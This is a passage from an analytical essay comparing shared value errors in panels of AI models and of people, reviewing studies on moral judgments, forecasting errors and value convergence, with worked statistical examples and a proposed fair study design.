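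*The Argument from Agreement* (Sauer, 2019) treats moral agreement as evidence against realism. It argues that if mind-independent moral facts existed, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, and that we don't find much. Critics of realism usually argue instead that people disagree too much for such facts to exist. Whichever side is right, the causes of agreement matter more for the two panels than the amount of it.

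A common inheritance can also make people's values change together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell think evolution gave people both tribal and inclusive tendencies, and that signs of a threat from outsiders bring out the tribal ones. If so, people who hear the same frightening news about foreigners may come to share a larger error, at least by a standard that gives foreigners equal weight.

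### Whether reflection would bring people together

Idealized human values provide a single standard only if reflection would lead people to much the same values. Carlsmith calls this convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Some disagreements would probably disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about its effects. The philosopher Derek Parfit was hopeful about future agreement because people have been reasoning about ethics without religion for a relatively short time.

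Other disagreements may be harder to resolve. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white Americans in the South than in the North, which the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They trace this culture to settlers from herding communities, where a reputation for violence helped deter cattle thieves. Some philosophers tentatively suggest that this moral difference would persist even if both sides knew all the facts and reasoned well.

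People's present agreement may also be misleading, because they have done so little moral reflection. Forethought compares them to two walkers who start at the same spot. After 10 metres each, the walkers are bound to be close together, but they might be far apart after 100 miles.

Forethought thinks convergence is unlikely if subjectivism is true, meaning that what is right depends on what people prefer. On the simplest version, an outcome is better if you prefer it, and people's preferences clearly differ. Most people care much more about whether they starve than about whether others do. On a more sophisticated version, an outcome is better if you would prefer it after idealized reflection. But if no way of reflecting is objectively correct, people can choose different ways. One person might trust their first intuitions, another might trust simple theories, and a third might refuse to move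 far from their original views.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If no objective facts settle which experiences are best, Forethought sees no reason to expect the two people to choose the same ones.

Convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because everyone could discover the same moral truth. But that truth may seem alien to people and conflict with what they want. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning it, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn it and carry on as before. For example, everyone might know that they should spend more on animals and still not want to, in which case they would share a value error without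 having any mistaken beliefs.

If subjectivism is true and people don't converge, each person has their own values on reflection, and there is no single set of idealized human values. People then lose part of their advantage over AI systems, because a stranger's reflective values can also be wrong by one's own standard. Carlsmith similarly notes that different humans begin their reflection from different places, as humans and AI systems do, and that it is unclear how close two starting points need to be.

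### Errors that models inherit from people

Models learn from human writing and human preferences, so their shared error on any issue can be written as *h* + *t*, where *h* is the error that people share and *t* is the difference between the average model and the average person. We can call *t* the distortion from training. It includes the effects of raters' quirks, developers' rules, commercial pressure and learning mostly from people who write a lot. This distortion can also improve a model's values.

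Over many issues, let *H* be the average of *h*² and *T* the average of *t*². The models' average squared shared error is then

*H* + *T* + 2*c*√(*HT*),

where *c* measures how closely the changes made by training line up with human errors. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if training always pushes against the human error in proportion to its size.

Suppose *H* is 4 and *T* is 1. If training's changes are unrelated to human errors, the two add up and the models' total is 5. If training halves every human error, *c* is −1 and the total is 1. Training can help without being that precise, because the models do better than people whenever *c* is below −0.25. Larger changes need to be more accurate. If *T* is 16, training overshoots so far that the models are no better than people even when *c* is −1.

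If training adds an unrelated distortion, a panel that gives people and models equal weight has a squared shared error of *H* + *T*/4, which is higher than for people alone. Adding models to a human panel can reduce its shared error only if training has corrected some of what people get wrong.

In the animal example, suppose people would spend 4 percent on average. One developer trains its models to care more about animals than most people do, and those models would spend 12 percent. Another developer's raters and customers prefer models that rarely mention animals, and its models would spend 2 percent. These figures are invented, as are the right shares given below.

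| Reference standard | Right share | People's shared error (4%) | First developer's models (12%) | Second developer's models (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized human values | 6% | 2 points too low | 6 too high | 4 too low |
| A moral truth that counts animals heavily | 30% | 26 too low | 18 too low | 28 too low |
| The values of a person indifferent to animals | 0% | 4 too high | 12 too high | 2 too high |
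| The values of a committed Jain | 50% | 46 too low | 38 too low | 48 too low |

The second developer's models add to the human error by the first two standards, but they come closest to what the indifferent person wants. The first developer's models overcorrect if the standard is idealized human values, and don't correct enough if it is a moral truth that counts animals heavily.

### Comparing populations without an agreed standard

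The comparison has some meaning even before people agree on a standard, because surveys can still measure how much the members of each population differ from each other and how far the average model is from the average person. But the shared error can't be measured without a standard.

People can also agree on which of two populations has the smaller shared error without agreeing on the right answer. If people would spend 4 percent on average and models would spend 12, the models' shared error is smaller when the right share is above the midpoint of 8 percent, and larger when it is below. A utilitarian who favours 30 percent and a Jain who favours 50 can therefore agree that these models are closer. Thinking that people should spend more than they do isn't enough to reach that conclusion, because someone who favours 6 percent thinks so too but is closer to the average person than to the average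 model.

A person who is unsure about the standard can weigh the possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that the right share is 6 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent. The probability-weighted average is 8.4 percent. This is just above the midpoint, so the models have a slightly smaller expected squared error, even though people are probably nearly right.

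That calculation assumes that a 10-point error is equally bad by every standard. Subjectivists might reject this, since they see no reason to care about distance from a moral truth they don't think exists.

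## What studies find when they compare models with people

Studies that give the same moral questions to AI models and people usually find that the models agree with each other more than the people do. Most of these studies have no standard for which answers are correct, so the agreement doesn't show that models share more value errors. Many also test the two groups differently, for example by asking each model thousands of questions and each person about a hundred.

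### Verdicts and reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). From an existing collection, they selected 500 short moral questions, such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Three people from a pool of five answered each question, as did three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four open models. On average, pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for pairs of people.

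The difference was larger for reasons than for verdicts. On some questions, people and models also chose the principles behind their verdicts from a list of ten, which included avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The overlap between two respondents is the number of principles both chose, divided by the number at least one chose.

| What the researchers compared | Two people | Two leading models | Two open models | A person and a model |
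|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind judgments of wrongdoing (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles relevant to an excuse (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Main reason for judging what someone deserves (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

On the last two measures, the open models agreed with one another less than people did, although all four come from Google's Gemma family or build on it. Related models can evidently give quite different reasons. Some of the disagreement may reflect poor performance. One of the four matched the majority of people on only 50.5 percent of the questions about overall welfare, about what guessing would achieve.

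The models' reasons also differed from people's in a consistent way. In one question, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, but every model called it morally wrong.

Machidon and colleagues use the majority verdict of the three people as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth. If we treat that verdict as correct, each leading model errs on about 11 percent of the questions. Two of these models disagree on 8.8 percent, so they must err together on about 7 percent of the questions. If their errors were independent, they would err together on 1.3 percent. The correlation between their errors is therefore about 0.56.

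We can't do the same calculation for people, because two people out of three can never both be in the minority. Some of the models' joint errors may also depend on which three people answered. For example, all three thought that a man who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved good publicity from that customer, while the leading models gave the opposite answer. Three other people might have agreed with the models. A fair test would compare both the models' and the people's answers with the judgment of a separate, larger group.

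### Everyday dilemmas and stories

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 user verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They reworded the dilemmas to make them harder for models to recognize, then asked ten models for verdicts and explanations. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all their mentions of values, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, but models relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

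About 32 users judged each dilemma, and the researchers asked each model for the same number of verdicts. The variation among one model's verdicts mostly shows how much chance affects its output, so they are not like verdicts from 32 different people.

The researchers also tested a panel that drew its verdicts from all ten models. They measured the gap between how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable. The gap averaged 22 percentage points for the panel, 23 for the best single model and 29 across the ten models. If the models had departed from human opinion independently, pooling them should have reduced the gap to roughly 10 points, so most of the departure was shared across models.

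However, much of this departure may not be error. The dilemmas were spread evenly from those that split users in half to those on which all users agreed. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points, because it would never reproduce the minority's view. The gap is thus partly a measure of how consistent a model is. Still, Russo and colleagues found that on the most divisive dilemmas the models often settled on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable, which looks more like a shared lean than an effect of consistency.

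Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, studied the morals that readers draw from stories. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages and asked three people to write a moral for each summary in each language, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models wrote morals for the same stories. The researchers then used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning.

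Most of the models wrote morals for the same story that were more alike across languages than people's were. "Justice" appeared in 12 of the 14 morals that GPT-4o wrote for one story. Two small models varied more than people did, though probably because their morals were worse. Like the Reddit study, this one compares many people with repeated answers from one model. It shows that one model's morals vary less across cultures than those of different people do, but not how much models differ from one another.

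Wu and Piper replaced about 12 percent of the morals collected from people because they looked as if an AI system might have written them. This could have made people seem more varied than they are, but the results were similar when they put the discarded morals back.

The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were closer to an individual reader than two readers of the same language were to each other. Wu and Piper suggest that these models produce something near the average human moral. Such a model would have little individual error by human standards but would share any error the average reader has.

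Models also tend to justify their verdicts in similar ways. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six moral dilemmas from 13 models and sorted them by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86 percent belonged to the two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with about 20 percent for people. The human figure is a general norm, and nobody gave these six dilemmas to a matching group of people. An AI judge assigned the stages. Some models appealed to abstract principles while choosing actions that fitted a lower stage, so similar explanations are weak evidence that models would act alike.

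### How noise can look like diversity

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme contrast. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The participants were ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and 47 people born in the United States. The researchers calculated how often each participant chose each value, then correlated these profiles. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, but ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

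Most of the models in the study answered all 15,000 questions several times, while each person answered about 107. Suppose everyone had identical values and their answers differed only by chance. Suppose also that the true rates at which they chose the ten values averaged 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The profiles of two people who answered 107 questions each would then have a correlation of only about 0.5, while those of two models that answered 15,000 each would have a correlation above 0.99. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a correlation as low as −0.79, so some of the people really did differ. But the study greatly exaggerates how much more people differ than models do.

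People are also inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues repeated some questions with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69.4 percent of the time. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that large models were at least as consistent as 165 people across rewordings of a question and across questions on the same topic. A study that asks each person a question once will therefore count some of people's inconsistency as differences in values between them.

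The average model's profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this result. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents and found that most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. A shift in the average accounted for about 92 percent of the gap, measured as a squared distance.

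Both findings can be true, because correlation ignores a constant shift. If the average person gives three values scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the average model gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score differs by 2 points. If present human values are the standard, a shift common to many models is a shared error.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than people in any country did. As with the Reddit verdicts, this result compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different people. The spread between the 106 models' averages would be more relevant to a panel of models.

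### Models and doctors

The best counterexample comes from medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 leading models and 25 American physicians. In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The researchers used each participant's decisions to estimate how much weight that participant gave to four values: patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

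On a standard measure of divergence, two models' priorities differed by 0.0998 on average, and two physicians' by 0.1135. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error is too wide to show that the two groups are equally varied. The results are consistent with the models being anywhere from less than half as varied as the physicians to about a third more varied.

Each physician judged each case once, while each model judged it ten times. Chance should therefore have inflated the measured differences between physicians more than those between models, so the models may actually vary as much as the physicians do. This counts against the idea that models are always much more alike than people.

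Although the models varied, several differed from the physicians in the same direction. Four models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the physicians' pooled priorities than 95 percent of individual physicians were. All four gave autonomy a weight of 6 to 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for the physicians. If the physicians' priorities are the standard, a panel of these four models would share a large error.

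The models in the Reddit study, by contrast, mentioned autonomy more than any other value. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results may not conflict. But a value that a model often mentions in its explanations may still have little influence on what it recommends.

Chandak and colleagues also point out that a patient normally talks to one model, so the variety among models doesn't help that patient. Eleven of the 12 models typically gave the same answer each time they were shown the same case, even when physicians were sharply divided on it.

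### Open-ended answers

Other studies use tasks with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where texts on unrelated subjects score between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

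In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will be similar even if they contain different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8, their threshold for comparison. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor with 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and perhaps many people would have chosen a river too.

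Studies that include people mostly find that models are more alike than people are. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that models' answers to creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did, even after allowing for differences in the answers' structure. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that answers from 105 models were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. For trees, 95 percent of the models' answers were "oak". But *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 24 people and 24 models and found that the people's uniqueness scores were only slightly more varied.

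*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and people choose to highlight in online articles. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed with each other about five times as much as two readers did. But the readers highlighted for their own purposes while the models followed an instruction, which probably made the readers seem more varied.

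These studies show that models from different companies often make the same choice when the task doesn't require it. They don't measure value errors, because there is nothing wrong with naming an oak or highlighting a particular sentence.

### Whether models become more alike as they improve

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had more similar preferences. The paper is an influential source for the claim that AI systems converge in their values as they become more capable. If this trend continues, future panels of AI systems will be less varied than present ones.

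Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that two models from 2026 agreed with each other roughly three times as much as two from 2024 did, and that the smallest models agreed with each other no more than people did. *The One-Word Census* found that the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist with successive releases, although the latest Claude models reversed this trend.

Other evidence suggests that models' values are less correlated. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared models of three sizes on consumer choices, such as travel destinations, and found almost no correlation between their preferences. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) studied three families of models and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how readily it accepted limits on human rights.

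These newer studies measure different things, and none repeats the original test of preferences with current models. The results about highlighting and single words concern habits more than values. The human rights result is about values, but it covers only three model families. It is therefore unclear whether values converge as models improve. If they do, it might be because each model is losing its individual errors, which would make all of them better.

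### Personas and value profiles

If models are too alike, developers could try telling each one to play a different character. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a change of prompt reliably made open-ended answers more diverse.

Simple personas have been less successful with moral questions. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as forum users of particular ages and genders, and the gap from human opinion averaged 29 points. Personas based on users' past activity on Reddit produced a gap of 27 points. Both gaps were larger than the best model's gap with no persona. In the study of story morals, Wu and Piper told each model to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, but most models varied less across languages than people did. Kasat and colleagues asked models to respond as moral philosophers, but this did not significantly change the models' stage of reasoning. That is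 a weak test because philosophers are especially likely to appeal to abstract principles.

More detailed instructions about values worked better. For each topic, Russo and colleagues drew sets of values in proportion to how often people had mentioned them, then told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The gap between the model's judgments and human opinion fell from 22 points to 8, and the share of mentions that went to the ten most common values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent.

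But the researchers put human variety into the prompts by taking the values from the same forum users whose verdicts they wanted the model to match. Their result shows that a model can apply a range of values that people supply, not that models have such a range of their own.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) argues that a single model with one assigned value can't represent a human population, and tests ways of combining many such models. But up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value, according to an estimate the paper cites, so a population in which each member prioritizes one value could be much more varied than any real group of people.

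More variety also does nothing about shared error if the personas' answers are merely scattered around the model's usual one.

### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Factual questions have agreed answers, so there is less dispute about what counts as an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

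Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75 percent of the people who get a question wrong choose the same option, and the rest divide equally between the other two wrong options, then two people who err independently will agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² of the time, or about 59 percent. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this rate for the 71 models. Without knowing how often people choose the same wrong answers to these questions, we can't tell whether models are unusual.

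Tempting wrong answers may also partly explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. The best models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on hard questions or on questions where the answer key is wrong. On such questions, two very different models could choose the same answer and both be marked wrong.

In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

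This conclusion depends heavily on how Spiro calculates errors. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters answering the same question therefore have the same number subtracted from their forecasts, which by itself creates a correlation between their errors.

Two forecasters who know nothing can still have highly correlated errors. Each might give every event a probability of 0.5 plus independent random noise with a variance of 0.01. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The 0.25 is common to both, which makes the correlation 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. This is higher than the correlation among the three models, so by this measure the two forecasters would be closer to a single oracle than the models are.

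Spiro's other figures suggest that the models disagreed a lot. We can calculate from the models' accuracy and error correlations that two models' forecasts for the same event were typically 25 to 30 percentage points apart.

The human range doesn't come from the same questions either. Spiro credits it to a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, which predates Metaculus. Human forecasters on Metaculus would probably score far above 0.3 by Spiro's method. If two unbiased people each had an average squared error of 0.15, slightly better than the best of the three models, their forecasts would have to differ by about 46 percentage points for the correlation to fall to 0.3. If they differed by 30 points, the correlation would be 0.7.

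In the study, all three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is good evidence of a shared error, but the correlation doesn't measure it because it is calculated after subtracting each model's average error. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave them about 11 points too high.

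People may have had a similar bias. Spiro compares the models' average errors with those of the Metaculus crowd on questions resolved before ChatGPT launched.

| Topic | Questions | Models' average error (points) | Crowd's average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | 8 too high | 0 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | 7 too high | 7 too high |
| Health | 34 | 12 too high | 2 too low |
| Society | 31 | 17 too high | 13 too high |
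| Technology | 16 | 25 too high | 25 too high |

Across all these questions, the crowd's forecasts were about 7 points too high. The correlation between the two columns of errors is 0.87, and Spiro infers that models inherited their biases from people. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because there are only five topics, and without technology the correlation falls to 0.55. Both sets of errors are also measured against the same outcomes, so if unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology. On the questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, of which there were only about 60, the correlation was −0.28.

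Comparing the accuracy of the pooled forecasts is more informative. Averaging the three models' forecasts would reduce their squared error from about 0.175 to 0.150, still well above the crowd's 0.084. But the crowd had at least 20 members per question, many of them experienced, and they could follow the news. Spiro doesn't report how accurate the crowd's individual members were, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from independent errors.

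Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to a value judgment than an exam question is. For models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Subtracting a common number affects this result too, because each error was the model's rating minus one human rating, so any oddity in the human rating counted as an error that all 20 models shared.

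### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair study would include equal numbers of people and models, perhaps 25 of each. The people would come from several countries, and the models from as many developers as possible. Both groups would answer the same questions with the same instructions, in two separate sessions. The researchers would write new questions that no model could have seen in training, and supervise the people so they couldn't consult an AI system.

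Researchers should ask for amounts, such as what share of a large resource to spend on farmed animals, foreigners or people born after 2200, because a yes-or-no answer shows only whether someone is above or below a threshold. The choice of topics also matters. People's errors about etiquette could be nearly independent even if they all give too little weight to farmed animals.

The researchers would choose several reference standards before collecting answers, then report the results for each. To approximate idealized human values, they could use the average view of a separate group of people who had spent several weeks studying and discussing the questions. For one person's values, they could use the answers of randomly chosen people who weren't on either panel. They could also use the answers implied by moral theories, such as one that gives equal weight to all suffering.

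They could then estimate shared error by multiplying two members' errors on the same question. If one member would give animals 10 points too many and another 6 too many, the product is 60. If the second would give 6 too few, the product is −60. When members' individual errors are unrelated, their contributions cancel out over many pairs and questions, and the average product equals *S*, the average square of the shared error. Unlike a correlation, this average includes any amount by which everyone is too high or too low.

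Multiplying a member's first-session error by the same member's second-session error gives an estimate of *S* + *I*, the shared and individual error together. Momentary lapses cancel out because they differ between sessions. This would keep researchers from mistaking a person's inconsistency for a difference in values.

For example, suppose the average product is 40 for two different people and 200 for the same person in two sessions, while the corresponding figures for models are 90 and 110. Then *S* is 40 and *I* is 160 for people, and *S* is 90 and *I* is 20 for models. Leaving lapses aside, the average of five people's answers has an expected squared error of 40 + 160/5, or 72. For five models, it is 90 + 20/5, or 94. The panel of people is more accurate, although each model is more accurate than each person.

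This approach also works better when the standard is imperfect. Random mistakes in the standard add the same amount to both populations' *S*, on average, so the difference between the populations is still meaningful. The correlations are no longer meaningful, because the same mistakes raise both, as the outcomes did in Spiro's study.

The researchers could also give the models personas or value profiles and repeat the test. If the prompts worked as intended, *S* would fall. If only *I* rose, the models would look more diverse, but a panel of them would be slightly worse.

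## Whether agreement in familiar cases lasts under strong optimization

Most comparisons between people and models use everyday questions, such as whether a driver has a good excuse for not paying a toll. But a panel with a century's income to spend can choose plans unlike anything its members have experienced. Two members who agree about the toll may disagree completely about those plans.

Suppose Maya and Tom each score many plans, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If they search a thousand plans and pick Maya's favourite, it will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above average for her and 2.9 for Tom. With a million plans, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4. A wider search also helps Tom as long as the correlation stays at 0.9. But the best plans in a very wide search may be so strange that Maya's and Tom's scores for them are unrelated. In that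 case, Maya's favourite is, on average, no better for Tom than a random plan. Surveys about tolls and excuses can show that the correlation is 0.9 for familiar plans, but not whether it holds for strange ones.

### Moral views at the extremes

Carlsmith draws on the blogger Scott Alexander to argue that human agreement might not last under strong optimization. Alexander thinks moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people built them to fit those cases. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might lead to endless songs of praise. Alexander compares this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Any line will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but a passenger who stays on could end up in Richmond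 or Warm Springs, depending on the line.

Ordinary cases can't reveal which rule someone is following, because the things people value usually occur together. Healthy people with loving families tend to be happy and to have much of what they want. A child who hears adults call such lives good could conclude that happiness matters, or that getting what you want does, and nobody would notice the difference until they considered someone who had one without the other.

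Similar people can also want very different futures. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of the two groups often think alike and belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who now work together against poverty but would each see the other's ideal future as a terrible loss.

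If this is right, people's errors are less correlated at the extremes than everyday surveys suggest. However, the people in these examples follow one principle wherever it leads. Most people don't, and might reject both the rats and the endless singing.

Forethought gives a reason to doubt that agreement in familiar cases will last, and it applies to everyone. People agree on health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people must decide what they want them for. Two people could each list improvements to the world, most urgent first, and find that their lists match for many items before they diverge.

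### The best possible life

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain, while preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both want to cure diseases, because illness is painful and stops people from doing what they want. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Hedonist's score | Preference theorist's score |
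|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cure one common disease | 10 | 9 |
| Cure several | 20 | 22 |
| Cure them all | 30 | 28 |
| Lives of unbroken bliss, with hardly any desires | 1,000 | 5 |
| Lives of ambitious projects that succeed | 40 | 1,000 |

The scores for the first four plans have a correlation of 0.99. In a survey about medicine, the hedonist and the preference theorist would appear to have almost the same values. But each thinks the other's ideal is only slightly better than curing every disease, or even worse than that.

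Merging their goals doesn't help them much. The ambitious lives have the highest total, at 1,040 against 1,005 for bliss, so the preference theorist gets everything and the hedonist gets 40. If the hedonist had scored the ambitious lives at 4 instead of 40, bliss would have won. So a difference that hardly matters to either of them can decide which one gets almost nothing.

They could do better if both gave some third kind of life a score of, say, 700. Whether such a life exists depends on the details of their views, and their agreement about diseases isn't evidence either way.

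### Whether reflection brings people together

Optimists think people would agree about extreme cases too if they thought hard enough, because much of their disagreement comes from factual mistakes or from errors in reasoning that they would admit once someone pointed them out. Advanced AI systems could help correct both. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be unsuited to philosophy. If so, the fact that people still disagree about morality is weak evidence that better thinkers would too.

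Correcting widespread mistakes, such as ignoring scale in the drowning birds case, should also reduce shared error, even if people never fully agree.

But the hedonist and the preference theorist may not be making this kind of mistake. Both could know exactly what each life would be like and still prefer different ones. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view that failed predictions correct false beliefs but don't correct goals in the same way. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why AI systems could end up with almost any values as they reflect. Carlsmith asks why the same explanation wouldn't apply to people, who also have conflicting motives to sort out.

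Forethought compares reflection to two walkers leaving the same spot. If each walker takes one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and 141 metres apart after 10,000. If every step also takes them 1 percent of the way back towards some common point, they will typically stay within about 10 metres of each other, however long they walk. Similarly, even a weak pull towards the same answer would keep people's values close. Facts and logic may provide such a pull on some questions, but perhaps not on which life is best.

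The walkers could also drift in the same direction. Suppose the right values are at the starting point, and each step carries both walkers an extra tenth of a metre north. After 100 steps, the drift and the random wandering each amount to about 10 metres, so half of the walkers' squared error is shared. After 10,000 steps, they have drifted 1,000 metres and wandered about 100, so 99 percent of their squared error is shared, even though they are further apart than they were after 100 steps. A persuasive but mistaken argument or an AI adviser that everyone consults could have this effect on people.

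People may also limit their own reflection. Forethought points out that politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are right. Similarly, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that many years of moral reflection would lead you to give the money to strangers, you would probably still buy the present. People who behave like this would keep many of their present differences, and their present shared errors too.

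If human values converge when people reflect on them, AI systems' values might converge to the same point. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says it isn't clear that the characters of current AI systems are far outside the human range. He also notes that AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty very early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. But he thinks their motives may well turn out to be strange in ways their behaviour hasn't yet revealed.

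### What models learn from ambiguous examples

AI systems also learn from cases in which several features occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these features models pick up. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices that a fictional user had made between two AI assistants. In one example, a lawyer always chose an assistant that avoided harm and gave frequent feedback over one that corrected past errors and gave little feedback. The lawyer might care about avoiding harm or might just like frequent feedback.

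The test question then swapped the feedback styles, so the harm-avoiding assistant gave little feedback and the error-correcting one gave a lot. The model had to predict which assistant the lawyer would choose. Its score is the proportion of these questions where it followed the value (avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (frequent feedback). A model that guessed would score 0.5.

The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, averaged 0.30, with scores ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the models had no common tendency, some should have scored above 0.5, but all nine scored below it. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and giving more examples made almost no difference. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the user's underlying values, the average rose only to 0.33.

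The models also tended to choose the surface feature on the same questions. Two models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time on average. If each had independently followed the value on 30 percent of questions, they would have agreed only 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Models from different developers agreed 72 percent of the time, almost as often as models from the same developer (77 percent).

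If following the surface feature is an error, majority voting would make the error more frequent. If five independent models each chose the surface feature 70 percent of the time, a majority would choose it about 84 percent of the time. Independence helps a vote only when the models are right more often than wrong.

This may not be an error, though, because both explanations fit the lawyer's choices equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The test also measures how models interpret someone else's choices, not what the models themselves value.

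There is also no human score to compare with the models' 0.30, so people might have followed the surface feature too. People only checked the materials. When told which value a user held, they picked the matching assistant 91 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models. The models could therefore recognize the values but didn't infer them from examples. The nine models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

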